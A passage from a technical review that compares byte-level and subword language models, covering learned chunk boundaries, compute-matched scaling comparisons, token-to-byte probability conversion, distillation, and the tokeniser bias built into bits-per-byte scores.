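For each possible byte, Bolmo's output layer gives two probabilities, one that the byte appears and ends a chunk, and one that it appears without ending a chunk. Adding the two gives the model's prediction for that byte, and adding the chunk-ending probabilities across all bytes gives its prediction of whether a chunk ends there. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, 2026) proposes that training could change either prediction while leaving the other almost unchanged.

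This is still a hypothesis. Haltiuk describes two experiments, neither of which had been run when the paper appeared in August 2026. The first would train a Bolmo-style model to match another model's byte predictions, and test whether it gains that model's abilities while keeping its own cuts. The second would train a model to make new cuts while holding its byte predictions fixed. The preliminary measurements show only that models can differ substantially in where they cut text, and that Bolmo cuts it in nearly the same places as the tokeniser it copied.

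The second experiment may well be difficult, because changing the cuts changes which bytes the transformer receives as one vector. Haltiuk acknowledges that this alters the input to the part of the model that holds most of its knowledge. A transformer that has learned facts about "flower" as one chunk might have to learn to retrieve them from "flow" and "er". Tokenised models can often retrieve facts from unusual splits, though usually less accurately, which suggests that a model's knowledge can be partly separated from the way its text is cut.

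### Discovered units or a compression target?

The prediction loss alone doesn't teach these models to cut text into words. Dauncey and Wattenhofer report that, without a target rate, their model would put a cut after every byte, since running the large network more often improves prediction and the loss doesn't penalise the extra computation. They also trained small models with targets of one cut per two, four and six bytes, adjusting the number of layers so that all used the same amount of computation. With a target of two, the model cut the text into almost uniform pairs of bytes, with extra cuts at full stops. Only the models with targets of four and six cut at spaces, and they also split some long words. The model with two-byte chunks had the lowest loss, so word-like chunks weren't the best choice for models this small.

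The target chunk size also influences where a model cuts. Cutting English text at spaces gives 6.0 bytes per chunk, the same target Hwang and colleagues chose for their one-level H-Net. A model that has to make about one cut per word has a good chance of making it at the space.

A target chunk length sets the number of cuts but not their positions. Equal chunks of five bytes meet a five-byte target exactly, but in Neitemeier and colleagues' experiment they produced a much higher loss than H-Net's learned cuts at the same rate. Dauncey and Wattenhofer's model started with roughly equal cutting probabilities everywhere and had no rule about spaces, so it must have learned from the rewards to cut at spaces. The average chunk length can also differ from the target depending on the data. With the same target of nine bytes, H-Net's chunks averaged 5.8 bytes in Chinese and 7.2 in code. *Dynamic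 Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) allows more of this variation by penalising the model only when its rate of cutting leaves a set range.

So researchers choose the approximate size of the units, and training finds where units of that size are most useful. The positions can reasonably be called discovered, but only relative to that target size and the rest of the design. There may also be no single best set of positions. Neitemeier and colleagues' two larger models have almost identical losses, 0.6126 and 0.6128 bits per byte, although one cuts at bytes that are much harder to predict. The team suggests that stronger light layers make the exact position of the cuts less important. If that is right, the cuts may become less informative about language as these models grow, because a model that can predict well with many different segmentations gains little from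 cutting the text into words.

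## Comparing the two kinds of model fairly

A plain byte-level model runs all its layers at every letter, so it does four or five times as much computation on a text as a subword model of the same size. If it predicts better, the reason could be that it receives the letters or that it does more computation on each word.

### Equal size or equal computation

Wang and colleagues trained families of byte-level and subword models with different amounts of computation and fitted a formula to the results:

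loss = E + A ÷ M^α + B ÷ V^β

M is the number of arithmetic operations per symbol, V is the number of bytes of training text, and the other letters are fitted constants, including E, the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. These fits give the best model size for each compute budget. Among the best models of each kind, the byte-level model has the lower loss when both have the same number of parameters, but the subword model has the lower loss when both use the same amount of training computation.

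The byte-level models in this comparison had two advantages that the subword models lacked: the extra input tables for strings of bytes and the early training on four-byte blocks. Wang and colleagues also fitted curves for both kinds of model with and without these extras. Putting a model size and a compute budget into their formulas gives the following losses, in bits per byte.

| Model | 250 million parameters | 10¹⁹ operations |
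|---|---|---|
| Byte-level, plain | 1.099 | 1.147 |
| Byte-level, with extras | 1.048 | 1.121 |
| Subword, plain | 1.123 | 1.070 |
| Subword, with extras | 1.099 | 1.056 |

At equal size, the byte-level model leads by 0.075 if it alone has the extras, but by only 0.024 if neither model has them. Most of this smaller lead comes from the way Wang and colleagues count parameters. About a fifth of the subword model's 250 million parameters are in its output table, which has a row for each of 49,152 tokens, so a byte-level model of the same total size can have larger layers. When the plain models have layers of the same width and have each read about 10 billion bytes of text, their fitted losses are almost equal, at 1.123 and 1.127. The plain byte-level model therefore needs about four times as much computation to reach nearly the same loss. On these figures, the extra computation makes up for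 the missing tokeniser but brings little further improvement.

Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found much the same in *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, using ordinary transformers without the extras. Byte-level and subword models had nearly the same loss for the same amount of training text, but byte-level models were well behind at first when compared at equal computation. A byte-level model needed 7.9 times as much computation as a subword model to reach 1.0 bits per byte, and 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8.

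Lee and colleagues project that the two will perform equally well at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly six times their largest budget. Such projections are fragile. In Wang and colleagues' fits, plain byte-level models have a slightly higher value of E than plain subword models (0.874 against 0.859), so they would never catch up. When both kinds of model have the extras, the byte-level models have the lower value (0.815 against 0.846).

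The two studies also disagree about benchmark scores. Lee and colleagues compared 717-million-parameter models trained on the same text. The subword model averaged 46.2% on seven tasks, and the byte-level model averaged 44.2% even though it used more computation. Wang and colleagues found that the byte-level models scored higher at every size on a set of question-answering tasks. At 3 billion parameters, for example, they scored 58.6% against 56.8%.

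The extras are a likely reason for this disagreement. Wang and colleagues say their two kinds of model trained on about the same amount of text, but their calculation assumes ordinary training. By their figures, block training would have given the byte-level models about two-thirds more text than the subword models.

### Running the layers four times

A more direct way to separate the effect of letters from the effect of computation is to give a subword model more computation but no letters. Wang and colleagues ran all the layers of a subword model four times, feeding the output of each pass into the next, and the model made its prediction after the fourth. Each pass used the same parameters, so the model did about four times as much computation per token but was no larger.

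The amounts of computation match closely. At each training step, the byte-level models processed 1,048,576 bytes and the subword models processed 262,144 tokens. Four passes over 262,144 tokens also total 1,048,576 tokens.

The repeated passes closed most of the gap in bits per byte between the subword and byte-level models, and raised the subword models' question-answering scores above those of the standard byte-level models at every size. The repeated-layer models had neither extra and, if the estimate above is right, were trained on less text.

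The result shows that a model can predict about as well as these byte-level models without seeing letters. It doesn't prove that the byte-level models' advantage came from computation, since two models can reach the same loss in different ways, but the fitted curves suggest that the extras contributed a good deal of it. Still, anyone who claims that letters improve general prediction now has to show a benefit that four passes over subwords don't provide.

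### When the order of the letters breaks down

How much more computation a model needs with bytes than with subwords also depends on what it learns to predict. Lee and colleagues trained masked diffusion models, which fill in missing symbols in any order instead of always predicting the next one. To reach 1.2 bits per byte, these models needed 34 times as much computation with bytes as with subwords.

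Lee and colleagues think this is because a left-to-right model always has an unbroken run of earlier letters to learn common strings from, while a diffusion model may have only scattered ones. To test this, they trained left-to-right models on text in a fixed scrambled order. Scrambling whole sequences hurt a byte-level model much more than a subword model. When they scrambled bytes only within blocks of eight, the byte-level model recovered most of its performance and did better than a subword model trained on fully scrambled sequences.

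A token keeps its letters together even when the neighbouring tokens are missing. A byte-level model relies on the surrounding text to group letters, which is easy to overlook when the text is always in order.

### The best length for a token

Language models can use units of many lengths besides single bytes and ordinary subwords. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the unit in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, using the Byte Latent Transformer because changing its entropy threshold changes the average chunk length without changing the vocabulary. They trained 988 such models, with chunks averaging from 1 to 12 bytes, and another 320 models on characters or subwords.

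For English, the best models were trained on about 60 bytes of text per parameter, however long the chunks the text was split into. A well-known rule is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, but token length varies, so the rule gives very different amounts of text for different tokenisers. Limisiewicz and colleagues recommend matching bytes instead.

Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their best byte-level models used about 3.2 times as much text per parameter as their subword models. Block training probably explains much of the difference. For plain models with a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, their formulas give 52 bytes per parameter for the byte-level model and 42 for the subword model, so the ratio is much closer to constant.

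Limisiewicz and colleagues also found that each compute budget has a best chunk length, with both longer and shorter chunks giving a higher loss. The best length was 3.69 bytes at 10²⁰ operations and 3.33 bytes at 2 × 10²¹. The table shows the lowest loss they reached with characters and with three subword tokenisers. One is Llama 3's tokeniser with 90% of its vocabulary disabled, which makes its tokens shorter. Another, SuperBPE, lets tokens cover several words.

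| Units | Bytes per unit | 10¹⁹ operations | 10²⁰ operations | 2 × 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1.01 | 1.268 | 1.052 | 0.903 |
| BPE, 90% disabled | 3.71 | 1.082 | 0.955 | 0.847 |
| BPE, full vocabulary | 4.57 | 1.064 | 0.946 | 0.848 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 1.068 | 0.953 | 0.858 |

The gap between characters and ordinary BPE shrinks from 0.204 to 0.055 as the budget grows. At the largest budget, the tokeniser with 90% of its vocabulary disabled does very slightly better than the full one. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that shorter tokens help because they give the model more steps, and so more computation, for the same text. Wang and colleagues' repeated layers add computation without adding steps, and also lower the loss.

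It isn't clear how far this trend goes. The fitted formula for the best length is T₀ ÷ C^δ, where C is the budget. The best length would fall to one byte at around 10³⁶ operations with the constants for the Byte Latent Transformer, but at around 10²⁵ with those for subword models. These estimates are too far apart to establish when single bytes will become the best choice, if they ever do.

The best chunk length also depends on how much information each byte contains. Limisiewicz and colleagues inserted a dummy byte between every pair of bytes in English text, which doubled its length but added no information. The best chunk length rose from 3.71 bytes to 6.97. For Hindi, which needs about 2.6 times as many bytes as English for the same content, the best length was 8.09 bytes. A byte is therefore an arbitrary smallest unit of text, because how much meaning it carries depends on the writing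 system and the encoding.

### From token probabilities to byte probabilities

Researchers can also compare the models' predictions directly by converting token probabilities into byte probabilities, as Phan and colleagues did for their artificial two-letter source. To do this, Hayase and colleagues list the token sequences that cover the text so far, including those whose last token extends past the end of the text. They then group the sequences by the next byte and add up the probabilities in each group.

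Suppose the text so far is "new", and the vocabulary has the tokens "new" and "newest". The model gives a probability of 0.10 to "new" and 0.30 to "newest". After the token "new", it gives 0.6 to "e", as in "newer", and 0.4 to a space.

| Tokens | Next byte after "new" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| newest | e | 0.30 |
| new + e | e | 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| new + space | space | 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 |

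The total is 0.40, so the probability of "e" is 0.36 ÷ 0.40 = 90%, and the probability of a space is 10%. If we had given the model the token "new" and used its next-token probabilities, the result for "e" would have been 60%, because that method ignores "newest".

Generating text one byte at a time this way is slower than generating tokens. But to complete a prompt that stops in the middle of a token, the program needs the calculation only once. It picks one of the possible token sequences according to their probabilities, then continues with ordinary tokens.

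*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* gives an exact method for converting a token-level model into a character-level one, and a faster approximation. On four public models, the approximation was accurate even with little computation, and it significantly improved their scores in bits per byte. This is probably because a string can be split into tokens in several ways, but the usual score counts only the standard split. Adding the other splits can only raise the string's probability. Published scores may therefore put subword models at a slight disadvantage against byte-level models, for which each string has only one encoding.

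Conversion allows comparisons that token probabilities alone don't. Wang and colleagues could use it to measure a subword model's loss on each letter, instead of spreading each token's loss evenly across its letters, and check whether the loss is high on the same letters as in a byte-level model. Researchers could also look for word boundaries in a tokenised model's uncertainty, using the rules that Goriely and Buttery applied to phonemes. Phan and colleagues' later paper, *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024), uses bytes as a common alphabet to combine the predictions of models with different vocabularies.

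### A byte-level student with a tokenised teacher

The same conversion makes it possible to train a byte-level model to imitate a tokenised one. In distillation, a small student model learns to match the probabilities of a larger teacher, not just the symbol that came next in the training text. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) distilled Llama 3-8B into byte-level students.

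Exact conversion takes a lot of compute here because it requires extra runs of the teacher. Marathe and colleagues use the example of "Tiramisu", which the teacher receives as T+iram+isu. After "iram", the teacher assigns a probability of 0.5 to "isu", 0.125 to "isk" and 0.125 to "is". After "is", the student needs a probability for the next byte. Because the teacher's token could have ended at "is", calculating that probability requires running the teacher again on T+iram+is.

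A cheap approximation ignores that possibility and shares the probability between the other two tokens, which gives "u" 80% and "k" 20%. Marathe and colleagues' alternative adds one symbol to the student's vocabulary to mark the end of a token. The student's target after "is" is then:

- "u": 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 66.7%
- "k": 0.125 ÷ 0.75 = 16.7%
- end of token: 0.125 ÷ 0.75 = 16.7%

This preserves the teacher's distribution exactly. The chance of reaching "is" is 0.75, and 0.75 × 66.7% equals the 0.5 that the teacher assigned to "isu". But the student no longer works without a tokeniser, because its training text has an end symbol after every token and it must learn to place these symbols.

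All the students had 1.28 billion parameters in their layers and trained on up to a trillion bytes of text. The token-level student did best with little computation but levelled off sooner. The table gives the limits that Marathe and colleagues predict from their fitted curves, with accuracy averaged over six tasks.

| Student | Operations per token's worth of text | Predicted limit, bits per byte | Predicted limit, accuracy |
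|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 8.2 billion | 0.941 | 48.4% |
| Bytes, approximate conversion | 39.7 billion | 0.902 | 50.5% |
| Bytes with end symbol | 51.9 billion | 0.898 | 52.4% |

The students that do more computation have better predicted limits, so this study has the same confound as the others. It lacks the obvious control, a token-level student with repeated layers. The end symbol both makes the targets exact and adds about 31% to the computation. When Marathe and colleagues trained students without a teacher, the end symbol raised predicted accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.9 points in distillation. This suggests that the exact targets matter more than the additional computation, though the accuracy figures are all extrapolations.

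They also report that the student with the end symbol can match the token-level student's limit with about a sixth of the text. This figure comes from comparing the students at equal computation. The byte-level student spends 6.3 times as much computation on each piece of text, so it would read about a sixth as much. It would reach that limit at a budget of 6.3 × 10²² operations, which is at least five times that of their largest run.

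### The score of a model that has learned nothing

Most of these comparisons use bits per byte, which researchers often describe as independent of the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested that description on untrained models. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to every symbol in its vocabulary, so its score is

bits per byte = log₂(vocabulary size) ÷ average bytes per token

An untrained byte-level model scores 8 bits per byte, while an untrained model with a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens averaging four bytes each scores about 3.6 (14.6 bits per token ÷ 4). The tokenised model's score is less than half as high, although neither model has learned anything.

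On real English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained BPE models scored lowest, at 3.24, with a vocabulary of 24,114. The best vocabulary size was 504 for Hindi and 117,360 for Russian. BPE gives untrained models an advantage because its tokens are common strings, so guessing tokens at random produces common strings more often than guessing bytes at random. A tokeniser that cut text into fixed two-byte blocks would learn nothing from data. An untrained model using its 256² = 65,536 tokens would score 16 ÷ 2 = 8, the same as with single bytes.

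Converting the tokenised model's predictions to bytes doesn't remove the head start, because the conversion preserves the probability of every text. Training removes most of it. The models in Limisiewicz and colleagues' table score around 1, and the gap between characters and BPE shrinks as the budget grows, as expected if the character-level models were learning what BPE provided at the start. The score correctly measures how many bits a model and its tokeniser together need to encode a text, but it doesn't show how much of the result is due to each.

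### Lower loss and better answers

A lower score in bits per byte doesn't guarantee better performance on tasks. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined existing models that shared a 24-layer design and training documents but used 85 different tokenisers. They compared each model's bits per byte on a benchmark's text with its score on that benchmark. If fewer bits per byte meant better answers, the correlations would be strongly negative. They were +0.02 for a grammar test, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests, and −0.30 for school maths.

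These correlations may understate the connection. The models' benchmark scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as repeated runs with the same tokeniser would, so noise accounted for much of the variation. The result also doesn't apply to comparisons between models of different sizes, where lower loss usually comes with better answers.

Part of the mismatch has a simple explanation. On a multiple-choice question where each option is one fixed string, the loss on the right answer is the sum of two terms:

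−log p(right answer) = −log p(any of the options) − log p(right answer, given one of the options)

Suppose the options for the capital of France are "Paris" and "Lyon". One model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, because it gives most of the probability to other wordings. Another gives them 0.2 and 0.3. The loss on "Paris" is 5.6 bits for the first model, which chooses correctly, and 2.3 bits for the second, which chooses wrongly. Accuracy depends only on which option is more probable, while bits per byte also depends on how much probability the model gives to the answer format. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this format term accounted for most of the difference in bits per byte among 49 trained models with different tokenisers, on all four benchmarks they tested.

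Marathe and colleagues had this problem in their comparison. At about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, all four kinds of byte-level model achieved fewer bits per byte than the token-level model trained without a teacher, but they did worse on most tasks.

### Why no score can be neutral

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no replacement for bits per byte can have all three of these properties:

- **Truth wins:** with a given tokeniser, no other predictions score as well as the true probabilities.
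- **Same predictions, same score:** two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however they split it.
- **Untrained models tie:** models that have learned nothing get the same score with any tokeniser.

The proof uses two untrained models, A and B, whose tokenisers lead them to give texts different probabilities. Suppose A's probabilities happen to be the true ones. In principle, a model with A's tokeniser could copy B's predictions exactly. A must score better than this copy, because true probabilities must score better than false ones. The copy must get the same score as B, because their predictions are the same. So A scores better than B, and the two untrained models don't tie.

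Bits per byte has the first two properties, but it doesn't make untrained models tie. Researchers could make them tie by subtracting each tokeniser's untrained score, but then two models with identical predictions could get different scores. The adjusted score would measure how much the network had learned beyond its tokeniser, which is closer to the subject here, but it couldn't be used to tell which model predicts text better.

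### Which comparisons are still safe

The head start mainly weakens conclusions that rest on small differences in bits per byte between byte-level and subword models. Examples include the budget at which Lee and colleagues expect the two to perform equally well, the small lead of plain byte-level models at equal size, and H-Net's lower loss than a tokenised model on Chinese. These results still show which system encodes the text in fewer bits, but not which network has learned more.

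Comparisons between models with the same starting point are safer. H-Net and a model with equal five-byte chunks both predict one of 256 bytes, so neither has an advantage at the start. The same is true of subword models with and without repeated layers, as long as they share a tokeniser. The improvement from four passes is therefore sound, but the claim that it closes most of the gap to byte-level models still depends on comparing scores across tokenisers.

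Spelling accuracy measures whether a model writes the right letters, so it doesn't depend on bits per byte. Extra computation doesn't explain the byte-level models' advantage here either. Wang and colleagues' smallest byte-level model, with 200 million parameters, does less than half as much computation on a given text as their 3-billion-parameter subword model, yet it scored far higher on the CUTE spelling and editing tasks. With an image encoder attached, it also matched the larger model at reading text in pictures, scoring 35.1% against 34.7% on a benchmark that includes handwriting and meaningless strings of letters.
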